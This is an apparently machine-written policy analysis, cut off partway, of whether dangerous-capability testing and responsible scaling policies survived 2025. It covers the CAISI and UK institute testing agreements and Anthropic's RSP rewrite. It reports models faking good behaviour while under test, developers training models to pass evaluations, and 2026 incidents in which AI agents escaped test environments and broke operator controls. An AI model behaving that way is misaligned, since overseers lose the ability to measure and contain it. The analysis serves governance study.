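# Whether the evaluation-centered AI safety policy program survived 2025 in substance

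## What the program proposed, what changed in 2025, and what would count as survival

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, cannot reliably predict a new model's abilities before they train it. Most new abilities are useful, but a few could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. From 2023, a loose coalition of researchers, companies and governments backed one policy for this problem, the evaluation-centered program. Testers would check each frontier model for these dangerous abilities, using tests called dangerous-capability evaluations. The results would determine whether the developer could train a stronger model or release the one it had.

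In the United States, the federal part of the program rested on Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, and on the US AI Safety Institute, a testing body in the Commerce Department. In 2025 the Trump administration revoked the order and removed "safety" from the institute's name. Whether the program survived in more than name depends on what it consisted of, which its founders defined fairly precisely.

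### Why tests with consequences

Much of the program's appeal came from an intermediate view of how hard alignment is, that is, how hard it is to get an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a statement from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes the range of possibilities. At the optimistic end, existing training methods already largely suffice, and a catastrophe from a safety failure is very unlikely. At the pessimistic end, nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than its makers, so nobody should build one. In between, catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it.

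If the danger from AI is real, solvable and detectable, it makes sense to let development continue until a test reveals a specific hazard. Optimists about that danger have little reason to limit training and pessimists want a halt, but both positions look like mistakes to people in the middle. Without limits, companies may build a dangerous model before anyone knows how to contain it. An immediate halt would also stop some of the research that could make such models safe. Anthropic argued that the most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. Anthropic also sells large models, so it had a commercial interest in this argument as well as a scientific one.

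That claim depends heavily on the word "detectable". Anthropic conceded that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. If so, a clean test result would be least informative when a mistake would do the most harm.

The middle view also favors the program only if there is enough time. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (Martin, Bullock and Katzke, 2024) compares three strategies across different levels of alignment difficulty and different arrival dates for AI that could fully replace a human remote worker. The strategy closest to the evaluation-centered program is "Cooperative Development", in which companies keep building under national and international regulation. The alternatives are a race by the United States and its allies to a commanding lead, and a global moratorium. If alignment is moderately difficult and the technology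 is more than twenty years away, Martin, Bullock and Katzke think cooperative development may work well. If it is five to twenty years away, they think the strategy needs far more sophisticated rules, because a model might defeat ordinary regulation by faking good behavior. On shorter timelines, they prefer the race or the moratorium. These are judgments rather than measurements, but they show that believing alignment is moderately difficult is not enough to decide which policy to prefer.

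Not everyone who backed the program held the middle view. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, helped develop the idea and urged companies to adopt it. Yet in *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10 and 90 percent if developers stayed on their current path and built AI soon. He wrote that the world would pause now if it were all up to him. He worked for conditional limits anyway, partly because he feared that a half-successful campaign for a halt might drive researchers to countries without a ban. He also feared that a ban on large training runs might let chips and algorithms keep improving, so that progress leapt ahead once the ban ended.

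His other reason was political. Some people find the risks far-fetched, some expect safety research to keep up, and some worry mainly about the United States falling behind. Few of them would agree to stop today, but all could agree that certain test results would justify stopping. Karnofsky disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and, through her, has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. A commenter on the post asked how much this explained his preference. His motives don't affect the coalition argument, but it works only if the tests are good enough to find the danger.

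### From a research paper to company policy

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 2023) set out the program. Its 21 authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper addressed harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It proposed dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure what a model could do, and alignment evaluations, which check whether it is inclined to do it.

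The program proposed testing at every stage. Before a large training run, the developer would test smaller and earlier models for warning signs, and it would repeat the tests at intervals during the run. Before release, outside researchers and auditors would get access to the model. Testing would continue after release because users find applications that nobody foresaw. A sufficiently worrying result would delay a planned training run or pause one already under way.

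Shevlane and colleagues wrote that evaluation results would "inform (or bind)" such decisions, and suggested that in a mature system a developer might need approval from an auditor or regulator before a risky run. Informing and binding are quite different policies. A government body that tests a model and passes its findings to the developer has informed a decision without binding anyone, and much of the later disagreement about survival is about whether that is enough.

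The group acknowledged three weak points. A model that understood its situation might behave well only while under test, which researchers now call evaluation awareness. Developers might train models to pass evaluations, much as Volkswagen gamed emissions tests. The group also called the supply of outside auditors "under-developed".

In March 2023, Anthropic said it planned to commit to developing models beyond a certain capability threshold only if it could meet safety standards. It published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 19 September. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, said that perhaps the most notable commitment was to pause scaling, delay new releases, or both, whenever the company's ability to build models exceeded its ability to follow the corresponding safety procedures. Anthropic credited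 the framework to ARC Evals, the evaluations team of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. The team later became the independent organization METR.

A week after Anthropic's policy, the ARC Evals team explained the idea publicly in METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). It defines an RSP as a policy that specifies what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to keep deploying or scaling. A good policy would say which observations mark the limit, what protections are necessary, and how the developer will catch early warning signs. It would also commit the developer to pause if protections could not catch up, and give outsiders a way to verify all this. Some readers worried that people would take the page to mean that RSPs were a good substitute for regulation. METR responded in October 2023 by editing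 the page to call RSPs a first step and to say that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient.

Governments took up the idea quickly. Britain promoted "responsible capability scaling" around its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write frontier safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris. These documents set out a developer's thresholds, tests and safeguards. The companies also pledged not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds.

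Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, September 2024) is the fullest introduction to the approach. By then three companies had relatively detailed frameworks, which already differed in how tightly a test result constrained the developer. OpenAI's barred the release of any model that still scored above "medium" risk after safeguards, and barred further development of any that scored above "high". Google DeepMind's defined critical capability levels but let the company choose safeguards case by case. If a model's capabilities outpaced its safeguards, Google DeepMind could halt work or adopt additional protocols, such as more precise tests.

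### One commitment, from test to pause

An if-then commitment is a developer's promise that if a model has a certain capability, the developer will delay release or further development until certain safeguards are in place. When the consequence is to hold back training or release, the promise is a scaling condition. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment essay gives an extended example.

The threshold, which he calls a tripwire, is a model's ability to coach a malicious person through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. In his rough definition, the person probably has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and with the model's help has a "substantial" chance of success, for instance more than 10 percent.

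Nobody can test for this directly, since that would mean asking people to make weapons. Testers might instead give two groups of non-experts harmless laboratory tasks that resemble the hard steps, let one group consult the model, and compare the results. That takes months and costs a lot. Most evaluations in 2024 were much simpler, such as asking the model biology or chemistry questions and comparing its answers with those of people working without a model.

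A simple test of this sort is useful mainly for ruling danger out. A model that does badly on easy questions is unlikely to be a good weapons adviser, so the developer can carry on. A model that does well might be dangerous or might have memorized similar questions, so the developer needs harder tests. If those tests also suggest danger, and the laboratory group with the model clearly outperforms the group without it, the developer need not wait for proof that the model has crossed the threshold. Better prompting or extra tools may bring out abilities that the testers missed, so a cautious commitment includes a buffer and takes effect when the threshold appears to be near.

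Two safeguards are then required. The first must reliably stop determined users from getting the dangerous advice, which a red team checks by trying every trick it can think of. The second must protect the model's weights, the numerical parameters that would let anyone who copied them run the model, well enough that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to steal them.

If the red team keeps getting through, the developer does not release the model. If the weights are not secure, the developer should not even store a model with this capability, which in practice probably means pausing development as soon as warning signs appear. Work resumes once both safeguards are good enough. This policy could appeal to both sceptics and people who expect the capability soon, provided that the developer kept to it. A sceptic who believes that no model will come near the threshold gives up little beyond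 the cost of running the tests, while someone who expects the capability next year gets serious protections by then.

METR and Karnofsky both accepted that a developer might keep scaling if a less careful competitor was about to overtake it. METR's conditions were that the developer should first exhaust other remedies, including intensive lobbying for regulation, and should tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. From the beginning, then, the design included a case in which rigorous testing would continue but the developer would not pause.

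### What changed in 2025

Governments had set up several AI safety bodies by the end of 2024. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, recounts that Britain announced £100 million in early 2023 for the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute, that the United States launched its own institute that November, and that an international network of such bodies followed a year later. Martin, Bullock and Katzke wrote in December 2024 that cooperative development needed the least change of any strategy because Western governments were already pursuing it.

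- 20 January 2025: President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148. The White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) is the formal notice to Congress.
- February: At the AI Action Summit in Paris, the United States and Britain refused to sign a closing statement that dealt with AI ethics. Vice President JD Vance criticized "hand-wringing about safety". The meeting produced investment pledges in the hundreds of billions.
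- February: After the summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (UK AISI).
- June: The Commerce Department renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".
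- 17 June: The leaders of the G7, the group of seven large industrial democracies, issued a Statement on AI for Prosperity.

In 2023 the G7's Hiroshima AI Process produced a voluntary code of conduct that called on developers to test for biological threats and for models that could copy themselves. Kraus found that the G7's 2025 statement did not use the word "safety" or mention AI-assisted biological threats. The leaders' main concerns were the strain on power grids and the risk that some people would miss out on the technology. In its opening paragraph the G7 (2025) still called for "secure, responsible, and trustworthy AI" that "mitigates negative externalities", but it dropped the specific language about dangerous capabilities that the program depends on.

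The revocation was the only one of these five events that removed a legal instrument. The others changed names, emphasis or diplomatic language, and testing remained part of both renamed institutes' remits. Kraus also uses "AI safety" more broadly than the program's founders did. His evidence of retreat includes an expired company pledge on elections and NATO's growing interest in adopting AI quickly, neither of which had much to do with deciding whether a company could train its next model. His survey is strong evidence that governments lost interest in talking about AI risk, but weaker evidence about what testers were doing.

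He is more useful on causes. He says Trump's election mattered a great deal, but France had begun planning its summit well before it. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy had already argued for voluntary self-regulation of general-purpose models, while the French company Mistral was trying to catch up with American competitors. If commercial rivalry was pushing governments in this direction before 2025, a different American president would not be enough to bring the old approach back.

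Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, looked back on the same period a year later. They also traced an institutional retreat through the titles of the summits, from "Safety" at Bletchley to "Action" in Paris and "Impact" in Delhi in 2026. But they found that outside testing had grown, with UK AISI, METR and other evaluators expanding their voluntary access to models before release. Public language and testing practice moved in opposite directions, so we can't reliably infer one from the other.

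### Five elements and two dates

A verdict on the program's substance therefore has to look past names, and it has to look at several things separately.

| Element | What it covers | What would count as survival |
|---|---|---|
| Testing capacity | The staff, money, methods and secure facilities needed to evaluate frontier models | Testers who can still do competent work on the newest models |
| Access to models | An outside tester's use of a model, above all before public release (pre-deployment access) | Access early and deep enough for the findings to matter |
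| Tests actually run | Completed evaluations of real frontier models for dangerous capabilities | New models undergo testing as a matter of course |
| Consequences tied to results | Safeguards, delays or halts that follow when a model reaches a threshold stated in advance | A bad result changes what the developer does |
| Power to enforce | Legal authority to compel testing or disclosure, to penalize a developer, or to stop a model | Someone other than the developer can act if the developer does not |

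Capacity is of little use without access, and both are of little use if nobody runs the tests. But an institute can have excellent staff, early access and a long record of completed evaluations without any company ever changing a release date because of them. A legislature can also authorize fines against developers before anyone has a reliable test on which to base them. Adding the five into one score would hide these cases.

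Whether weak enforcement in 2026 counts as a loss also depends on the baseline. By Karnofsky's description, company commitments had little outside oversight or enforcement in September 2024, so weak enforcement in 2026 need not be a decline from how the program operated then. It would still fall seriously short of the plan, because METR and Karnofsky both thought that voluntary promises would fail without regulation. In the schedule Karnofsky sketched, more organizations would publish commitments over the following one to two years, emphasis would then move to formal standards and third-party audits, and policymakers might be able to write regulations based on proven practices "as soon as two or so years from now".

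That schedule is one reason to judge the program at two dates. A judgment at the end of 2025, the year of the American reversal, covers what survived the first shock. A judgment in December 2026, just after Karnofsky's two-year mark, also covers later events, including Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy. A judgment that was right at the first date can be wrong at the second. In early October 2026, any claim about December is still partly a forecast.

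There are three competing views on whether the program survived 2025. The first is that testing survived under new names, and that government institutes and outside evaluators still examine frontier models for much the same dangers. The second is that the program lost its enforcement power and its link to conditions on scaling, so tests continue but the results don't determine whether a developer may go ahead. The third is that the program's requirements moved into the law of the European Union and some US states.

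## The case that testing survived under new names

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, disliked much of what the Biden administration did in the name of AI safety, but in early 2025 he urged the Trump administration to keep the US AI Safety Institute and give it more money. In Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*, he complained that "AI safety" had come to mean everything from biased algorithms and misinformation to existential risk, so many people in Washington suspected the institute of censoring chatbots. Ball thought this suspicion was mistaken, since most of the institute's staff worried about catastrophes and, as far as he knew, it had never published anything "woke".

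Ball considered protecting people from physical harm a basic function of government. He wanted officials to know before a model's release whether it could help someone start an epidemic or attack computer networks on a wide scale. OpenAI had just reported that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and Anthropic expected that its next model might need stronger safeguards. Ball argued that anyone who called such risks science fiction had to explain why both companies were wrong or lying. The institute already had skilled staff and agreements to test models before release, and if the administration closed it, someone would have to build it again.

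Ball also counted the institute's lack of regulatory power in its favor, since a body that only measured could not burden developers with rules. He was defending the part of the program that uses evaluations to inform decisions, but not the part that makes their results binding. By his standard, an institute that tests well is doing its job even if it never stops a model. Someone who backed the program because results would limit scaling would consider the same institute a remnant of that program.

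When the Commerce Department renamed the institute in June 2025, some advocates of AI regulation also saw continuity. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns on technology policy, published a statement by its president, Brad Carson, in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Carson welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and read the change as a sign of support from both parties, but he added that lawmakers still had to give the center enough resources and authority.

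In early 2026, defenders of company safety frameworks made the broader argument that the habit of testing for dangerous capabilities, then adding safeguards to match, had changed how developers behave. They conceded that no if-then commitment was about to cause a pause. One critic guessed that Anthropic's scaling policy had driven perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the company's safety-related work, which would be a nontrivial amount. This argument doesn't depend on the US government, but making it means giving up the scaling condition as the measure of success.

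### What the new remit kept and what it dropped

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the renamed center, CAISI, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement agency. According to NIST (2025), CAISI would be industry's primary contact in government for testing and joint research. Lutnick wanted its evaluations to "focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). He also told CAISI to look for hostile foreign influence in adversaries' systems. CIO Dive quoted him on finding vulnerabilities in systems "developed in the U.S. and abroad".

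| Item | US AI Safety Institute, to June 2025 | CAISI, from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Place in government | NIST | NIST |
| Testing before release | Yes, by voluntary agreement | Yes, by voluntary agreement |
| Risks | Safety risks in general, with a staff mainly concerned about catastrophic harm | "Demonstrable" risks, with cyber, biological and chemical risks as the examples |
| Foreign models | Outside the 2024 agreements, which covered two American companies | An explicit task, including checks for foreign influence |
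| Work with industry | Research on measuring and reducing risks | The same, plus a role as industry's main contact and a brief to promote American innovation |
| Legal power over developers | None | None |

The new list of risks had very little effect on dangerous-capability testing, because cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons were already its main subjects. Ball had wanted the government to separate these risks from arguments about bias. The word "demonstrable" could still exclude alignment evaluations, which were also part of Shevlane and colleagues' original plan, because few officials in mid-2025 would have called a misaligned model a demonstrated risk.

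The remit widened again after AI agents escaped their test environments in the summer of 2026. That October, NIST published ten voluntary practices with the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the practices concern incidents during training and evaluation in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and breaks the operator's controls. The AI system is the source of the attack in these incidents, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a computer system is the target. The agencies left out cases in which an outsider had tricked the AI system. They advised developers to assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in their confinement. This is close to the loss of control that Lutnick's examples had left out.

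The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had already given CAISI a leading role in evaluating frontier models for national security risks. The plan also called for the center to study Chinese models, so it confirmed the center's testing role while tying that role more closely to competition with China.

### The agreements of 2024 and 2026

The institute first gained access to models through agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which NIST announced in August 2024 in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* and called the first of their kind. According to the American National Standards Institute's *Supporting AI Safety, U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements* (2024), the government would get access to major new models before and after their public release, and the two sides would jointly research how to evaluate capabilities and risks and how to reduce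 the risks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) noted that these memorandums of understanding were not legally binding.

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* describes evaluations before release, assessment afterwards and joint research, much the same arrangement as in 2024. NIST presented the agreements as extensions of earlier partnerships, renegotiated to fit Lutnick's directives and the Action Plan.

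NIST also said that developers "frequently" hand over models with reduced or removed safeguards. A released model refuses many dangerous requests, and a tester who gets only refusals learns little about what the model could do for someone who got around them or stole its weights. With the safeguards off, the tester can measure that underlying ability. The word "frequently" suggests that the practice began before the announcement.

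The agreements allow testing in classified environments, where evaluators can use information about weapons or network defenses that they could not put into an ordinary test. Specialists from other parts of government can take part and give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. A private evaluator would find these arrangements hard to copy, so they are probably the best evidence that the US government kept a distinctive testing capacity rather than just an office with a similar name.

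By then, NIST said, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that remained unreleased. That's a respectable number for a small office, but it is a running total with no breakdown, so it doesn't show how many evaluations came after the renaming, how many finished before a model's release, or whether any developer changed a model in response. NIST said the agreements support "voluntary product improvements" but did not name any.

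The timing suggests that the administration had come to want testing for its own reasons. In *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*, Goldman (2026) traced the change to Anthropic's Mythos model, whose ability to find and exploit software flaws alarmed officials. The day after CAISI's announcement, the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said that officials were studying an order that would require future models to be "proven safe" before release, as new drugs are. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, called this a complete reversal and warned that evaluations could become a political tool that the administration wanted to own. Still, its decision to sign up three more companies suggests that it had a use for the tests.

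Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in May the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about the three agreements and gave no explanation. Two people familiar with the center told Transformer that the testing continued as before.

### Published methods, unpublished results

The center changed its name again in the autumn of 2026, from CAISI to CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. President Trump had signed an order in late September telling federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* points out that the new term covered exactly the same technologies as the old one, at least until officials could draft a new definition.

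One project continued through both renamings. In February 2025, the institute agreed to develop tests with Scale AI, a company that builds training data and evaluations. The first result, a chemistry benchmark called DualChem, appeared in October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 questions on subjects that have both legitimate and harmful uses, such as molecular design and synthesis. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level training checked them. Government officials had chosen to start with chemistry.

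Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the benchmark. The typical model answered about half the questions correctly, and the best about 67 percent. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, models did not refuse more often when a question carried high risk and offered little benefit. They answered most questions even when they had identified the possible misuse. Scale kept the questions private so that developers could not train models on them, a sensible response to the Volkswagen problem that worried Shevlane and colleagues.

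DualChem is good evidence that the institute's technical work continued after it was renamed, and it concerns a danger that the program's founders cared about. It's weaker evidence of the institute's capacity, because the first benchmark took about twenty months, during which developers released several generations of models, and the company did much of the work.

In November, the center turned to the harder kind of test that Karnofsky had described, which compares people working with and without a model's help. The extra ability the model provides is called uplift. With *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), NIST opened a draft guide to such evaluations for public comment until 22 February 2027. A common method would help outside testers and companies compare their findings, which they could rarely do when each designed its own study.

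These publications complicate the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), which reported earlier that month that the center had "stopped publishing its research". Transformer reported more specifically that in June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of particular models. The October practices and the November draft are about methods, so both accounts can be broadly right. Readers can learn how the center thinks a test should work, but they can no longer see what its tests found in a given model.

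This side of the argument is weaker now that the center has stopped publishing assessments. When it published them, outsiders could judge how rigorous its testing was. Now the evidence that it tests the newest models competently is largely NIST's own count and the word of people who know the center. The Associated Press reported that members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped.

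### Britain's institute and the international network

The case is easier to make for Britain. UK AISI also dropped "safety" from its name in 2025, but it kept growing relative to its American counterpart, CAISI. Transformer reports that it has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of the British one. The ratios differ because Transformer counted about $15 million a year for CAISI, including borrowed money, while the Associated Press counted only the $10 million that Congress provides. Both imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million a year.

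UK AISI's tests also leave more of a public record than CAISI's. Developers usually release a model with a system card, a document on its abilities, tests and risks. Transformer found several vulnerabilities credited to UK AISI, and none to CAISI, in the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. This shows that UK AISI gave the companies findings early enough, and in enough detail, for them to report. CAISI may also have found vulnerabilities but shared them privately or kept them classified.

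One British test simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and in May a newer version completed it in 6 of 10. A long chain of steps is more informative than a set of separate puzzles because an attacker has to use what it learns at one stage in the next and recover from its mistakes. But ten attempts is a small sample, and if the two versions were equally capable, chance alone would produce a gap this large more than a third of the time. The evidence that a model can complete the attack is therefore much stronger than the evidence of improvement between April and May.

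Like CAISI, UK AISI has no direct regulatory power. Transformer attributes the British institute's greater influence to its connections inside government. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and a former official of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ became its interim director. Britain's experience suggests that a purely advisory testing body can have influence if decision-makers are used to listening to it.

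The international network of institutes, founded in late 2024, was renamed too, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. The United States remained a member, which counts against the claim that it simply withdrew. CAISI and UK AISI also still had a memorandum on sharing research and model testing in mid-2026, according to Transformer, which considered UK AISI better at doing the work. But the United States could keep both its membership and the memorandum while doing very little joint testing, so neither shows how much it still took part.

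### How much capacity was left

CAISI's budget is the clearest weakness in the American case, although the renaming didn't cause it. Goldman notes that a 2024 spending bill included up to $10 million to establish the original institute. In January 2026 Congress again provided up to $10 million, now for CAISI. The nominal amount had barely changed, while the models and the range of things to test them for had grown enormously. Transformer's figure of $15 million also includes half of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years.

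Even the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank sympathetic to the administration, judged CAISI underfunded compared with its foreign peers. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (June 2026) reported that a House committee had backed a bill to authorize the center's funding and give it the statutory basis it lacks. The bill would raise funding only to $20 million, the most that House rules then allowed. A broader draft bill had proposed $100 million. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the smaller sum would let CAISI do roughly what it already did, "a little bit better".

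The institute's staff were at risk from the first day of Trump's second term, when the government's personnel office suggested that agencies consider firing probationary employees, who are easier to dismiss because they are new to their posts. Ball wrote that nearly all of the institute's staff were probationary, so firing them all would have ended it. He also wrote that the threat "did not come to fruition", and the personnel office later clarified that it was not ordering dismissals. The institute still lost its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, who left soon after the inauguration and later joined Anthropic, and the Associated Press mentions further departures without giving a number. But technical talent remained, including Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment work on OpenAI's models and was still CAISI's head of AI safety when Transformer wrote about it in mid-2026.

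The center had more trouble keeping a director. In April 2026, Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lasted four days. The Commerce Department said that Burns was still going through the hiring process when it chose somebody else (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). *The Washington Post* reported that the White House removed him after realizing that he had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. On either account, officials turned away someone with direct experience of frontier models as they were beginning to take those models seriously.

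His replacement, Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that a department official described his appointment as interim from the outset. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, and in November the center still had no permanent leader. An office can run tests without a permanent director, but it will probably have a harder time getting funding or bringing its findings to senior officials.

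That helps explain why the journalist David Sanger (2026) wrote that the institute "has been a bit player in the current AI debates" and contrasted it with Britain's larger and more powerful body. Transformer similarly judged that the center had only a peripheral part in the government's decisions about Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

Sanger was writing about influence, and an office with little influence can still test models competently. Ball could accept a center that never blocked a release. But his case also depended on serious discussion of the risks within the federal government, and testing doesn't provide that if nobody in charge consults the results. The American center met his standard for access to models much better than his standard for informing decisions.

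By November, two former officials had told the Associated Press that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Supporters of the arrangement hoped it would bring prominence and perhaps more money, while critics feared officials would soften or bury inconvenient findings. Outsiders will struggle to tell which is happening as long as the center's assessments of individual models stay unpublished.

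## The case that test results no longer set conditions on scaling

Neither CAISI nor UK AISI can block a model's training or release, so a bad test result could hold either back only if the developer had promised to act on it. Anthropic was the first company to publish a detailed promise of this kind. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research institute GovAI, counts eleven other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped the commitment to pause. That change is the best evidence that the program still tests models but no longer makes training or release depend on the results.

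### How a test result could stop training in 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, took effect on 14 May 2025. It paired capability thresholds with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the basic set for every Anthropic model at the time. A model that reached a threshold would need ASL-3 or, eventually, ASL-4.

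Two thresholds concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model would reach the lower one if it could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. Anthropic would compare the model's help with what the same people could have done with the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year. A model would reach the higher one if it could raise a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class state weapons program.

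The other two thresholds concerned AI research. The lower was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The higher was a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, which Anthropic roughly defined as two years of progress, at the average rate from 2018 to 2024, in a single year. It estimated that over that period the computation behind frontier models grew about 4.2-fold a year, that better algorithms added a factor of 2.8, and that improvements after training added a factor of 3. Multiplied together, these come to about 35-fold a year, so two years of progress would be 35 × 35, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

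Under these rules, Anthropic would first compare a new model with the last fully tested one. The new model needed a full assessment if it represented at least a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts both raw computation and better algorithms. It also needed one if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and prompting had accumulated. Otherwise Anthropic could go ahead without further tests.

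In a full assessment, Anthropic had to make the case that the model was unlikely to reach any threshold. Its staff would work out how someone might cause a catastrophe with the model and test for the skills involved. They would test versions without safety training and estimate how far the scores might rise before the next round of testing. If Anthropic could not make its case, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

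ASL-3 required deployment safeguards that could withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and security safeguards that could protect the model's weights from criminal groups, terrorists and corporate spies, though not from a state program that specifically targeted Anthropic. The company expected the security work alone to need roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees.

If these safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic could use faster interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking certain answers or moving the weights to an isolated network. If the interim measures also fell short, it would withdraw the model from use or delete the weights. It also promised not to train a model at least as capable as the one that needed ASL-3 security until that security was in place. Staff would monitor a new model's abilities during training and pause if it caught up with the earlier model.

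This was a real condition on scaling, but a fairly narrow one. Weak protection against misuse could keep a model from customers, but only weak protection against theft could stop training. Anthropic thought it would rarely need to withdraw a model or delete weights. It also never said what ASL-4 consisted of, although it promised to do so before training or deploying a model that reached the relevant thresholds. Two people inside the company, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, decided whether a model was below a threshold and whether the safeguards were good enough. If they decided to proceed, they had to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on the policy, but they didn't need approval from either.

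### What Anthropic promises now and what it only recommends

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

| Capability | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, Anthropic's own plan | Version 3.0, recommendation for the industry |
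|---|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | ASL-3 deployment and security safeguards | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that the model does not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Helping expert teams to make new chemical or biological weapons | ASL-4 safeguards, still undefined | ASL-3-level protections across more uses, and advice to policymakers on detection and response | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security near RAND Level 4 |
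| Sabotage by an AI system with extensive access | No separate threshold, but a written case on misaligned goals once a model could replace an entry-level researcher | Public reports on the systems' abilities, behavior, monitoring and risk | A strong argument that AI systems will not carry out such sabotage |
| Dramatic acceleration of research | At least ASL-4 security, and probably a written case on misaligned goals | Security research, logging of all critical AI development, alignment assessments and outside review | A strong argument covering users, thieves, malicious employees and the AI systems themselves |

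RAND Level 4, on a scale for the security of model weights from the research organization RAND, means protection against theft by states. In version 2.2, Anthropic expected to need security of this strength, which it called ASL-4, before it could go beyond the higher thresholds. In version 3.0, that level appears only among the recommendations. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. But the rewrite weakened the requirements for more capable future models, which were the program's main concern from the beginning.

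Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the list without explaining why, and it removed cyber operations, which version 2.2 had treated as a capability to watch rather than a formal threshold. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may have decided these risks were unlikely to end in catastrophe. The timing was awkward for cyber operations, because within two months Claude Mythos Preview completed UK AISI's simulated network attack.

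Version 3.0 commits Anthropic to a delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning roughly one that could compress two years of AI progress into one year.

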